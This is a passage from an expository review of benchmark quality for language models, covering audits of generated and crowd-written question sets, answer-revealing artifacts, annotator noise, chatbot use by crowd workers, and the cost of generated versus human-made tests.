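Zeng and colleagues measured how often this kind of error occurs. They had ChatGPT write a template for each relation from a description of its meaning, and people checked the templates. At first, 97.4% of the templates were accurate. After several rounds of correction, all were accurate, and 97.5% of a sample of the finished sentences were credible.

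A bad template damages every question built from it in the same way, so adding more questions does not help. However, correcting the template repairs them all. *FAME* covers 86 relations, which made it practical to check all the templates by hand, whereas checking all 128,000 items would have taken far more work.

### An audit of sixteen question sets

Zhang and colleagues carried out the broadest check of finished questions. They sampled more than 1,000 items from 16 public question sets used to test KG-RAG systems, which look up facts in a knowledge graph before a language model answers. They took 300 items from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) and 100 from WebQSP, the two sets that researchers use most, and 60 each from nearly all the others.

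Two people with experience in the field reviewed each item independently and then discussed any disagreements. They checked whether the answer key was correct and the question was clear. If the item came with a formal database query, they also checked whether the query matched the question.

By one count, an average of only 57% of the items were correct. The faulty answers were wrong, outdated or incomplete. In WebQSP, the listed answer to a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". Another question is who is president of Peru "now", and the listed answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. The faulty questions were ambiguous, too simple or had no factual answer, as in "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?"

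People wrote many of these questions, so 57% is not the accuracy of automatic generation. The table below groups the sets by how they were made. LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 share one result, and the last column is a simple average of the results in each row.

| Who made the questions | Share of items correct | Average |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote them | FreeBaseQA 99%, ComplexQuestions 63%, QALD-9-Plus 63%, QALD-9 62%, WebQSP 52% | 68% |
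| A program supplied facts or queries, and people worded or edited the questions | GraphQuestions 70%, KQA Pro 67%, CSQA 65%, CWQ 49%, SimpleDBpediaQA 43%, LC-QuAD 38%, GrailQA 30% | 52% |
| A program or language model did both | CFQ 72%, Dynamic-KGQA 45%, MetaQA 20% | 46% |

The human-written sets do better on average, but this depends heavily on FreeBaseQA, which consists of existing trivia questions that its makers linked to facts in a graph and human annotators then checked. Without it, the average for the human-written sets falls to 60%. CFQ, which a program generated from a grammar, did better than four of the five human-written sets. Each result is based on only 60 items and could easily be off by 12 points in either direction, and three sets are too few to represent fully automatic generation.

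Even with correct answers, FreeBaseQA is not a good test of these systems. GPT-4o answered 90% of its questions without access to a graph, and Zhang and colleagues considered the questions too simple.

Many of the sets depend on Freebase, a knowledge graph that closed in 2016, so an answer that was correct when the question was generated may be wrong today. The audit therefore combines errors made in generating the questions with answers that have since become outdated. Both lower a model's score, but only the generation errors are evidence about the method of generation.

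Even expert audits contain some errors. The auditors rejected one question partly because they thought that no standard time zone is 12.75 hours ahead of UTC, but the Chatham Islands in New Zealand use that offset. The question was still badly worded, so the verdict may have been right.

### Checking answers during generation

Zhang and colleagues built a generator, KGQAGen, to avoid the faults they had found. It uses a language model to write questions and Wikidata to check the answers:

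1. The program takes a subject from Wikipedia's list of vital articles and collects about 15 facts linked to it.
2. GPT-4.1 decides whether these facts can support a clear question with at least two hops. If they cannot, it names the most promising entries, and the program adds more facts about those.
3. Once there is enough material, GPT-4.1 writes a question, an answer and a database query that should produce the same answer. It also lists the facts needed to justify it.
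4. The program runs the query on Wikidata and keeps the item if the results match the answer. If they do not, a smaller model can revise the query up to three times, after which the program discards the item.

KGQAGen produced 15,451 questions from 16,000 starting subjects, and 10,787 of those questions passed the last step. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of the questions that passed, using the same method as in their audit, and judged 289 (96%) correct.

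That is a large improvement on most of the older sets, although it was their own dataset and too new to have gone out of date. Because each question comes with its query, they can rerun the queries as Wikidata changes and update or remove outdated items.

However, the check compares the answer with Wikidata, so it cannot detect a mistake in Wikidata itself. The old address for Roku would have passed. The same language model writes both the question and the query, so if it misunderstands a relation, it may make the same mistake in both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors and gaps in the graph can still affect the questions.

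### Human scores as a limit on noise

Richardson and Sabharwal did not audit their WordNet questions in this way, so the closest thing to an error rate is how often people agreed with the answer keys. For definitions and synonyms, five crowd workers answered each of 500 random questions, and the majority chose the keyed answer on 91.2% of the definition questions and 87.4% of the synonym questions.

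If every disagreement between the workers and the answer key were due to a faulty question, about 9% of the definition questions and 13% of the synonym questions would be faulty. These figures are a rough upper limit on the "little noise" that Richardson and Sabharwal mention. The limit is rough because workers can also agree with a faulty key, either by luck or because the other options look even worse.

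The actual error rate may be much lower, since the workers had almost no training and did not have to pass a test first. For example, someone who has never studied grammar could easily miss the synonym question about grammatical gender. Such a miss counts the same in the score as a question with a wrong answer key or two correct options.

To separate the two, an expert would have to look at the questions the workers missed. There were about 44 for definitions and 63 for synonyms, so this would not have taken long.

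Human scores on the other three sets were higher, at about 96%, but they are even less useful for measuring noise. They come from the gold-standard tests, from which Richardson and Sabharwal had already removed questions that workers got wrong. This filtering probably removed many bad items, along with some good ones that were merely difficult, so the scores cannot be used to estimate how many errors the generator made.

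### Options that give away the key

A question can be clear and have a correct answer key but still contain artifacts, which are patterns that let a model guess the answer. Artifacts are hard to find by reading items one at a time because they only show up across many questions. Researchers look for them with a partial-input test, in which they hide part of every item from a model, usually the question, leaving only the options. With five options, random guessing scores about 20%, so a score well above that means the options contain a clue.

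Richardson and Sabharwal used two kinds of model for this. One scores each option separately and picks the highest-scoring one. The other compares the options and picks the one least like the rest. They trained both on up to 3,000 items from the dataset being tested, so that the models could learn any pattern in it.

In the first version of DictionaryQA, a model that saw only the answer options scored 56%. This was partly because some distractors came from dictionary entries without example sentences, while the correct answer always came from an entry with one. The definitions in the two kinds of entry evidently differed enough for a model to tell them apart. After Richardson and Sabharwal removed those distractors, the best options-only score on the test questions was 33%.

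The repair did not bring the score down to chance, and the WordNet sets had clues of their own.

| Subject of the questions | Score by chance | Best options-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Broader types | 20% | 57% |
| Synonyms | 20% | 40% |
| Narrower types | 21% | 38% |
| Dictionary senses | 19% | 33% |
| Definitions | 20% | 29% |

The questions about broader types were the worst. On the development set, which researchers use to adjust a method before the final test, options-only models scored as high as 64%. A test score of 57% is consistent with the options giving away the correct answer in almost half of the questions and the model guessing at random on the rest. Richardson and Sabharwal tried several times to filter the data and to keep the same answers from appearing in both the training and test questions, but the problem remained and they could not explain it.

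One possible cause is that the correct answer is usually more general than the distractors. In the reconstructed item about trousers, the options are garment, bell-bottoms, breeches, skirt and kilt, and "garment" stands out even without the question. But the scores are not enough to prove this, and it may not be the whole explanation.

A model with a strong options-only score may still use the question when it is given one. The science models in the study also had less opportunity to exploit these patterns when they were tested without first training on the questions. The best of them, based on a language model called RoBERTa, scored 71% on broader types without this training and 88% after training on up to 3,000 of the questions. Some of the improvement may have come from learning what correct answers tend to look like.

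The result of a partial-input test also depends on the model used. On the development questions about broader types, a simple model using GloVe, an older method of representing words as numbers, scored 43% from the options alone, while a model based on the newer language model BERT scored 64%. A low score from a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark is free of artifacts.

### Guessing by current models

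Newer models are better at guessing the answer from the options alone, and newer benchmarks still allow it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports a score of 51% on MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images, without showing the model the question or the image. Each question has ten options, so guessing at random would score 10%. The problem also seems to be getting worse as more benchmark makers use language models to write the options.

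But guessing an answer without seeing the question can require knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When given only the answer options, these models scored higher than those in earlier work. In their written reasoning, they sometimes relied on shallow clues, but sometimes worked out what the missing question probably was and answered that. The paper argues that researchers should not treat every correct answer given without the question as a sign of a flaw in the test.

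*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice questions, tries to separate two ways a model can answer without seeing the question. In one of its examples, the correct answer is a soda can and the wrong options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might notice that people cannot easily recycle the other things and infer that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* has three language models answer from the options alone and guess the original question, and another model judges whether each guess has the same meaning as the real one.

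This distinction is harder to apply to questions from templates. In the trousers item, a model could infer from the five options that the question asks for a broad category of clothing, and choose "garment". That inference would use real knowledge of what the words mean and would be nearly right, but the model would get the point without showing any knowledge of what trousers are.

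## What goes wrong in crowd-annotated questions, and are they cleaner?

Crowd workers are unlikely to write that a chicken is a drinkable liquid. But they lose concentration, disagree with each other and copy the examples in their instructions, and some now paste in chatbot text. Their questions also contain clues to the answer, as questions made from templates do.

The makers of a crowd-annotated test usually start by writing instructions that describe the task and give a few examples. They post the task on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific and admit only workers who have a good record or pass a trial. Those workers write the questions and answers. In a careful project, several other workers then label each item, and the makers keep the answer with the most votes. Some projects skip the vote, and many do not report whether more than one person labelled each item.

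### Careless workers and ambiguous items

Some labels are wrong because the worker was not paying attention. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well people and language models decide whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers hired 41 crowd workers and had to discard the answers of 23.

Voting corrects many careless mistakes. If five workers each get 10% of the items wrong, independently, their majority is wrong on fewer than 1%. But an ambiguous item can split even careful workers. The vote still produces an answer, and the published test usually doesn't show how close the vote was.

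A noise audit of two commonsense tests, published in 2024, gives an idea of how common such splits are. One test was ComVE, in which "He drinks milk" makes sense and "He drinks apple" does not. The researchers paid 244 Mechanical Turk workers to label 2,000 of its sentences as plausible or implausible, and five workers labeled each sentence. They then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each level of agreement, scoring its answers against both the workers' majority label and ComVE's published key.

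| How the five workers voted | Sentences | ChatGPT's score by the majority | ChatGPT's score by the published key |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 1,249 (62%) | 95% | 95% |
| Four against one | 497 (25%) | 90% | 86% |
| Three against two | 254 (13%) | 70% | 76% |

On the most contested sentences, the two scores differ by six points, so the majority and the published key must disagree on at least six of those 100 sentences. The effect on the whole test is much smaller. ChatGPT scores between 90% and 91% with either key if one weights the three samples by how common each kind of sentence is.

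For example, workers disagreed about whether "a dog plays volleyball" is plausible, and neither side seems careless. However, the audit probably overstates the problem in ComVE itself, because its workers saw one sentence at a time, whereas the original task shows two similar sentences and asks which makes more sense.

The researchers also separated two sources of disagreement. Level noise, as the audit defines it, is variation in how readily workers call things plausible in general, measured by the spread of their average labels. Pattern noise is disagreement about particular sentences, which can occur even among workers with the same average. Pattern noise was much larger. Dropping the workers who had labelled few sentences reduced level noise but hardly changed pattern noise, so stricter selection of this kind would not have settled the contested items.

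Better-qualified annotators also disagreed. Six researchers and doctoral students labelled the other test, TG-CSR, which covers situations such as camping trips and dental appointments. When the auditors scored each annotator against the majority of the other five, the scores were typically above 85% but well short of 100%.

### An audit of human preferences

Errors are harder to count when workers choose the better of two answers. In HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations published by Anthropic, a person has picked one of two chatbot replies, and a model scores a point if it prefers the same one. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched its 8,552 test pairs for wrong choices without having anyone read them all:

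1. For each pair, they found 15 others with similar conversations.
2. They measured how likely a language model was to pick the reply that the person had chosen, first with no example and then after seeing one of the similar pairs with its label.
3. They flagged the 450 pairs where the examples changed this probability most unusually. A sharp fall suggests that the label conflicts with those of similar pairs. A sharp rise suggests that the model found the label very unlikely to begin with.
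4. They matched each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro whether either label was objectively wrong.

Gemini marked 191 labels as wrong, but some of these belonged to the similar pairs, so the figure is not a share of the 450. It marked the labels of 31.5% of the flagged pairs as wrong, compared with 18.4% of pairs chosen at random. In one of the obvious errors, a user who has been drinking asks about driving. The preferred reply suggests a test drive, while the rejected reply recommends a bus or an Uber.

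Other verdicts are much less certain. Song and colleagues gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, some of which were not among the 191 that Gemini found. All three agreed on only 38.

Differences in how strict each model is before it calls a label wrong cannot fully explain this, although Song and colleagues consider them the main cause. Gemini found a wrong label in 38% of the matched pairs, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. If Claude had merely been stricter than Gemini, it would have found wrong labels only in pairs where Gemini also did, and the two would have agreed on about 87% of all pairs. But agreement between any two models was only 60% to 68%, and random verdicts at the same rates would have produced 53% to 57%. The 38 label errors that all three models reported are therefore far more convincing than the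 other 153 that Gemini reported.

Some further evidence suggests that the labels are at fault. The choices of three models that took the test differed from the labels on 73% to 83% of the 191 items, compared with 35% to 39% across the whole test. On the 38 unanimous errors, the figure was 87% to 95%. But language models may share preferences that people do not, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, and no new human judges took part.

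Correcting or removing the 191 items raised one model's score only from 68.5% to 69.2%, but the search covered a small part of the test. If Gemini is right about 18.4% of random pairs, the whole test contains more than 1,500 wrong labels. The estimate could be quite different with the other models as judges.

### A few people write most of the questions

Screening tends to leave a small group of workers, and some of them write far more than others. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) obtained the writers' identities for three datasets, including OpenBookQA, which consists of science questions, and MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

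| Dataset | Items | Writers | Share written by the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% |

A single person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. If that person likes certain topics or phrases the correct answer in a certain way, that pattern appears in about a quarter of the dataset.

Geva and colleagues tested whether a model could pick up such habits. They trained the language model BERT to identify who wrote a question, and it recognised the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA well, scoring 0.76 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding the writer's identity to each question also raised BERT's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gains on the other two datasets were under two points, and the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance.

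They then trained BERT on examples from some writers and tested it on examples from others. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points compared with a random split of the same size, for all five groups of new writers they tried. On CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, it fell for only about half the groups.

To check whether new writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers, moved 10% to 30% of each one's questions into the training data, and tested BERT on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that BERT had needed to learn the writer's style. Accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, perhaps because many more people had written it.

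This matters less for current chatbots, which are usually tested without first training on thousands of questions by the same people. But the test is still narrower than its size suggests, because five hundred questions by one writer reflect one person's idea of what is worth asking, much as the questions in a semantic cluster all depend on one concept.

### Workers copy the examples

Test makers can also narrow a test through the instructions they give workers. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 crowd-made benchmarks whose instructions were public and included about eight examples on average. For each benchmark, the paper identified the most common wording in the examples. On average, this wording appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the questions that workers then wrote.

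Quoref tests whether models can tell who or what a text refers to. About 36% of the examples shown to its crowd workers began with "What is the name" or a similar phrase, as did about 59% of the questions the workers wrote. In the part of MC-TACO about how long events last, all the examples used "how long", as did 87.6% of the workers' questions.

When Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for MC-TACO and Quoref with no examples in the instructions, the common wording became substantially rarer. This suggests that the examples had influenced annotators, and that "how long" was not common only because it is the normal way to ask about duration. Normal usage may explain more of the repetition in some of the other benchmarks. The pattern for *Cosmos QA* is any question that starts with "what" and a verb such as "is" or "did", which English speakers hardly need an example to write.

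The effect on scores was modest when Parmar and colleagues trained models on the full training data of seven benchmarks. The smaller models averaged 56.4 on questions with the common wording and 52.4 on the rest, while the larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4. The gaps were much larger when the models trained only on questions with the common wording. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, the score was 75.7 on questions with that wording and 31.8 on the rest. This gap is not very surprising, since the model had seen only questions that ask "how many".

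### The first thing that comes to mind

The best-known artifacts in crowd-written data come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one definitely false. A model then has to sort such sentences into the three classes.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ran a partial-input test in which a simple word-counting program was given the new sentence without the caption. It classified 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common class. On MultiNLI, which workers wrote in a similar way but from more varied texts, the program scored 52% to 54%, compared with about 35% for the most common class.

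Workers evidently found quick ways to produce each kind of sentence. To write a false one, they often added a negative such as "nobody" or "never", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats were also common in false sentences, probably because many photos showed dogs. To write a sentence that might be true, workers tended to add a reason or purpose. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was doing so to provide for her family.

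True sentences were often vaguer versions of the caption, with "animal" in place of "dog" or "instrument" in place of "guitar". Some workers simply deleted words from the caption. In 8.8% of the true sentences, every word also appeared in the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others.

The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, they gave a sample true sentence about animals being outdoors and a sample sentence that might be true about some puppies running to catch a stick. "Outdoors" and "animal" became two of the words most typical of true sentences in SNLI.

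To see how much models had benefited, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test into sentences that their simple program got right and those it got wrong. Three of the best models of the time scored about 85% overall, with 92% to 93% on the easy part and 69% to 73% on the hard part. The gap somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the hard part includes the sentences whose clues point to the wrong class, but the models were still clearly weaker than their overall scores suggested.

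Extra labels don't remove these clues, because a worker who reviewed the sentence about the bamboo seller would rightly approve it. Deleting the affected items isn't a simple fix either, because if the makers removed every false sentence containing "no", the word would become a sign that a sentence was not false.

Later work found the same problem in other datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study of ten inference datasets in which models that never saw the original sentence did better on six than always guessing the most common class. SNLI has not changed, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest clues to a false sentence.

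Replacing the workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that when several models did the SNLI writing task, their sentences alone also revealed the class. A classifier trained on one model's sentences worked much better on another model's sentences than on people's, so the models' sentences probably share patterns that are less common in human writing.

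### Workers who use chatbots

A crowd-written test may now contain text from language models even if its makers didn't intend it. The amount seems to depend heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use when participants copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted in every written answer, or admitted to using AI.

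They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples were small, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 19% on Prolific and 70% to 93% on Mechanical Turk, but the gap is still clear. All the participants had approval ratings above 98% on their platform, so high ratings did not keep out the participants who were flagged. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

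Other estimates agree better for Prolific than for Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyses the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants from May to July 2025 and estimates that about 9% used AI or got answers from another outside source. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study, in which Mechanical Turk was the only worrying platform and chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of its responses. That is far below 83.7%, but a chatbot completing a survey differs from a person pasting in a few paragraphs of chatbot text.

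*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model. More than half of those 44 excluded such answers, but six had kept some without marking them. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

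Simple measures to stop participants from using AI have mixed results. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked not to use AI appeared to use it. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

These figures come from surveys and don't measure how often workers use a chatbot to write test questions. Workers who write questions are probably at least as tempted to use one, since inventing a question and four believable wrong answers takes more effort than giving an opinion. But test makers often work with a small group whom they know and can check. The 2025 data also predate the wide availability of AI agents that can operate a browser and fill in a whole form without pasting.

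### Are human-made tests cleaner?

Published error rates don't show whether crowd-annotated questions are cleaner, because they measure different things. Zeng and colleagues checked whether facts were true, whereas Yuan and colleagues counted ambiguous or unsupported questions. The 38% for ComVE counts sentences on which at least one worker in five dissented, while the 9% for the WordNet definition questions counts only those where most workers did not choose the keyed answer. A fair comparison needs the same people to judge both kinds of test by the same rules.

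In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for 12 Icelandic benchmarks, five of which they classed as synthetic or machine-translated. They drew a random 10% of each benchmark, up to 250 items, for 1,736 items in total. Three co-authors, all trained in both Icelandic linguistics and language technology, rated every item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The table shows eight of the 12 benchmarks.

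| Benchmark | How its makers produced the Icelandic items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag-IS | Machine translation | No valid items |
| MMLU-IS | Machine translation | Under 10% valid |
| ARC-IS, EuroEval version | Machine translation | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC-Challenge-IS, Miðeind version | Machine translation | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA-IS | A language model wrote them from Wikipedia | Under half valid |
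| IcelandicQA | A language model wrote them from Wikipedia, and people corrected them | Much better than MultiWikiQA-IS, with some errors |
| Belebele-IS | Human translation, according to its makers | Fairly few valid items |
| WinoGrande-IS | People translated and adapted them | No severely flawed items |

Some of the machine translation errors are glaring. One version of ARC, a set of American school science questions, changes Louis Pasteur's name to "Louis Guðmundsson". In the other version, one item consists entirely of the Icelandic word for "gases", written 399 times.

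The human-made benchmarks did better overall, but not all of them did well. In one Belebele-IS item, the correct option translates the country Turkey as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation, much as crowd workers now use chatbots. ScaLA-IS, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, counts as human-made in the study because people produced the original sentences. But a program made the versions meant to be ungrammatical by deleting or swapping words, and labelled them as wrong, so that part of ScaLA-IS is silver-standard in the terms used here. Some of those sentences are still good Icelandic.

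The ratings have weaknesses too. The raters sometimes knew that a benchmark was machine-made, which may have made them harsher, and they agreed poorly with each other on three of the five synthetic benchmarks. "Flawed" also covers spelling mistakes and clumsy phrasing that might not stop a model from answering correctly. The sample from MMLU-IS had only 28 items. These weaknesses probably don't explain the poor result for HellaSwag-IS, in which no rater accepted any of 250 items.

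Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both versions of ARC, yet one has nearly three times as many valid items as the other, so how people use a model evidently matters a great deal. Different language models wrote the questions in IcelandicQA and MultiWikiQA-IS. Both sets draw on Icelandic Wikipedia, but people checked only IcelandicQA. Its better result suggests that human checking can matter more than which model wrote the first draft.

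The study is much less useful for judging questions built from knowledge graphs, since none of its 12 benchmarks came from a knowledge graph. Most of the errors in its machine-translated sets arose in translation, and WordNetQA was not translated. The closest evidence is still the audit of sixteen question sets by Zhang and colleagues, in which the human-written sets did better on average than the fully automatic ones. But the audit included only three automatic sets, so it is weak evidence that crowd-written questions are cleaner.

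## What does each kind of benchmark cost?

The audits so far do not show that crowd-written questions are reliably cleaner than generated ones, so the choice between them depends largely on cost. Richardson and Sabharwal say they can generate their data at "virtually no cost". That is nearly true of each extra question, but a finished test also needs design, checking and repair.

### Fixed costs and costs per item

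Some costs are the same for 100 items as for 100,000. For a generated test, these include choosing a source, designing templates and writing the software. For a crowd test, they include writing the instructions and running a trial round. Other costs grow with every item: writing, labelling, checking and computing. A simple model adds the two:

total cost = fixed cost + number of items × cost per item

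Generation usually costs more to set up and less per item, so it becomes cheaper once the test is large enough. If *F* is the fixed cost and *c* the cost per item, the two methods cost the same at

break-even size = (*F* of generation − *F* of crowd) / (*c* of crowd − *c* of generation)

Values for *c* are fairly easy to find because dataset papers often report worker pay. The cost of the researchers' time, which probably makes up most of *F*, is much harder to find.

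### What people's questions cost

To build *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers $9 an hour to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph and wrote between four and five questions on average, or about 13 cents per question. The researchers also bought at least two more answers for each development and test question, at about 6 cents per answer.

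SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the paragraph does not answer, and checking became more expensive. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) reports an average of 4.8 answers per test question, at one minute each and $10.50 an hour. Checking therefore cost 84 cents per question, not including the cost of writing it.

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) report in *COMMONSENSEQA* a total cost of 33 cents per question, including distractors and two checks. They kept 12,247 of the 16,242 questions that workers wrote.

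Discarding questions can greatly raise the cost of each one kept. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) paid 40 cents for each pair of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, and 3 cents for each of three checks per sentence. Each sentence is one question, so a question cost 29 cents and all 77,000 cost roughly $22,000. About 53,000 passed the checks, at 42 cents each. A program then removed questions that a simple classifier found too easy, which left 12,282. Dividing the total cost among only those would give $1.82 each, though most of the removed questions still served as training data.

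More recent prices are higher. *QuALITY* (2021), a test about long texts, reports $2.10 per question for writing alone. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) reports $2 for writing a question and $2 for checking five, or 40 cents per check. Five workers checked each question, so each question cost $4 in all.

| Benchmark | Year | What the price covers | Price per question |
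|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2016 | Writing | About $0.13 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2018 | Writing and two checks | $0.33 |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | Writing and three checks | $0.42 per valid question |
| QuALITY | 2021 | Writing | $2.10 |
| *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* | 2022 | Writing and five checks | $4.00 |

Higher wages explain only a small part of the rise. Between SQuAD and the 2022 study, hourly pay went from $9 to about $15, but the time per question went from under a minute to about eight minutes. The older prices are also outdated because they were for questions that took little time and are too easy for current models.

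Experts cost far more. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of specialist academic knowledge, had a prize pool of $500,000. The best 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each. That is $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but most contributors won no money and wrote for a chance to be named as co-authors. The figure also excludes the time reviewers spent on about 13,000 questions.

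*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates a cost of $566,296 for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, or about $429 per task. The estimate assumes 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, paid at the occupation's normal wage. The paper labels the estimate low-to-medium confidence and describes it as a likely lower bound.

### What generated questions cost

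*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) uses language models to write questions from documents. With GPT-4.1, the most expensive model used, an average run cost $16, split evenly between writing the questions and testing models on them. Three documents in the paper's case study yielded about 200 questions each. If a typical run yields as many, the writing costs about 4 cents per question.

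Larger batches can cost even less per item. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates 5,900 questions about new images for about $30, or half a cent each. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), which builds tests for AI systems that act in physical or simulated spaces, uses about 11.45 million tokens and 86 minutes to produce 10,000 items. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, this would cost just over a cent per item.

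Generation can cost more than this. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests systems that research a topic and write a report. Its 144 cases cost $1,610.61 in calls to Claude Opus 4.8, or about $11 each, and 80% of that went to building the underlying knowledge graphs. WordNetQA had no such expense because WordNet already existed.

The reported cost of *DRBench Pro* also covers only the cases in the final test. Its makers built 720 cases and kept a fifth of them. If the discarded cases cost as much per case as the ones they kept, the total cost was about $8,050, or $56 for each case in the test.

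### When generation becomes cheaper

Suppose that a crowd test costs $1,000 to set up, a generator costs $5,000 (100 hours of work at $50 an hour), and each generated item costs 1 cent. A difficult generator could easily take several times as many hours.

The break-even size is about 1,000 items at the 2022 crowd price of $4 ($4,000 / $3.99) and 12,500 at the 2018 price of 33 cents. Rising crowd prices have therefore strengthened the case for generation, at least for tests that would need slow, careful writing.

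If people check every generated item as thoroughly as they check the crowd's items, five checks at 40 cents each add $2 per item. That halves the saving per item and doubles the break-even size to about 2,000 items. Generation is still cheaper for tests larger than that.

### Is the cost "virtually" nothing?

Richardson and Sabharwal paid for human answers to about 4,100 questions in their samples and gold-standard sets. Each question got five answers, for a total of at least 20,500, not counting answers to the questions they threw out.

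No price is reported for the answers. They would have cost about $600 at *WinoGrande*'s 3 cents per check, or about $8,200 at the 2022 price of 40 cents. The lower end seems more likely, since the questions are short. Even $8,200 is less than 3 cents for each of the 310,000 versions of the WordNet questions. "Virtually no cost" fairly describes adding one more item, but the whole project may have cost thousands of dollars, not counting the researchers' time.

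Human checks can cost more than generation. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) reports costs of about $3,200 for language models and $2,500 for human checks, but some of the checkers were volunteers. Paying everyone $15 an hour for the 455 hours of checking would have cost about $6,800, more than twice as much as the models. People checked only the cases that the automatic stages had not settled with confidence.

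One expert may be cheaper than a crowd. *KoBLEX* (2025), a test of Korean law, paid legal experts about $75 to revise 20 generated questions and evaluate 60 others. That is about 94 cents per question, less than half the price of five crowd checks in 2022, although the experts spent only about two minutes on each question.

A language model can also do the checking, but it isn't always cheaper. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares prices for labelling opinions in text. Three crowd labels cost 41 pence per example. One label from GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about 36 cents, and one from a model run on the researchers' own computers would cost at most a quarter of a cent.

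Repairs, such as Richardson and Sabharwal's work on the clues in their answer options, add to the cost. Majurski and Matuszek used about twice as much computing on development as on their final experiments. Generated items cost almost nothing, so ProbCT could reject 45% of its candidates at little expense, whereas each question that *WinoGrande* discarded had already cost 29 cents.

### Who paid for the graph?

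WordNet and Wikidata are free to use, but people had to enter the facts. *Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (2020) estimates that Cyc, a graph of common-sense knowledge that a small group of experts built by hand, cost $120 million, or $2 to $6 per statement. At the same rate, writing one statement about each of WordNet's 117,000 concepts would cost $234,000 to $702,000.

A team that uses WordNet can leave the cost of building the graph out of its budget, because that money has already been spent. If a language or field has no good graph, the team has to build one first, and this fixed cost may be so high that crowd annotation is cheaper at any realistic benchmark size.

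Language models can now build a graph for far less money, but with many more errors. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a graph of 100 million triples that GPT-4.1 produced for $14,136, or about 7,000 triples per dollar. In an evaluation, 75.5% of the triples were true and 19.5% were false. If a test were built directly on such a graph, about one in five answers in its key would be wrong, so much of the money saved would have to be spent on checking.

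### Running models on a very large test

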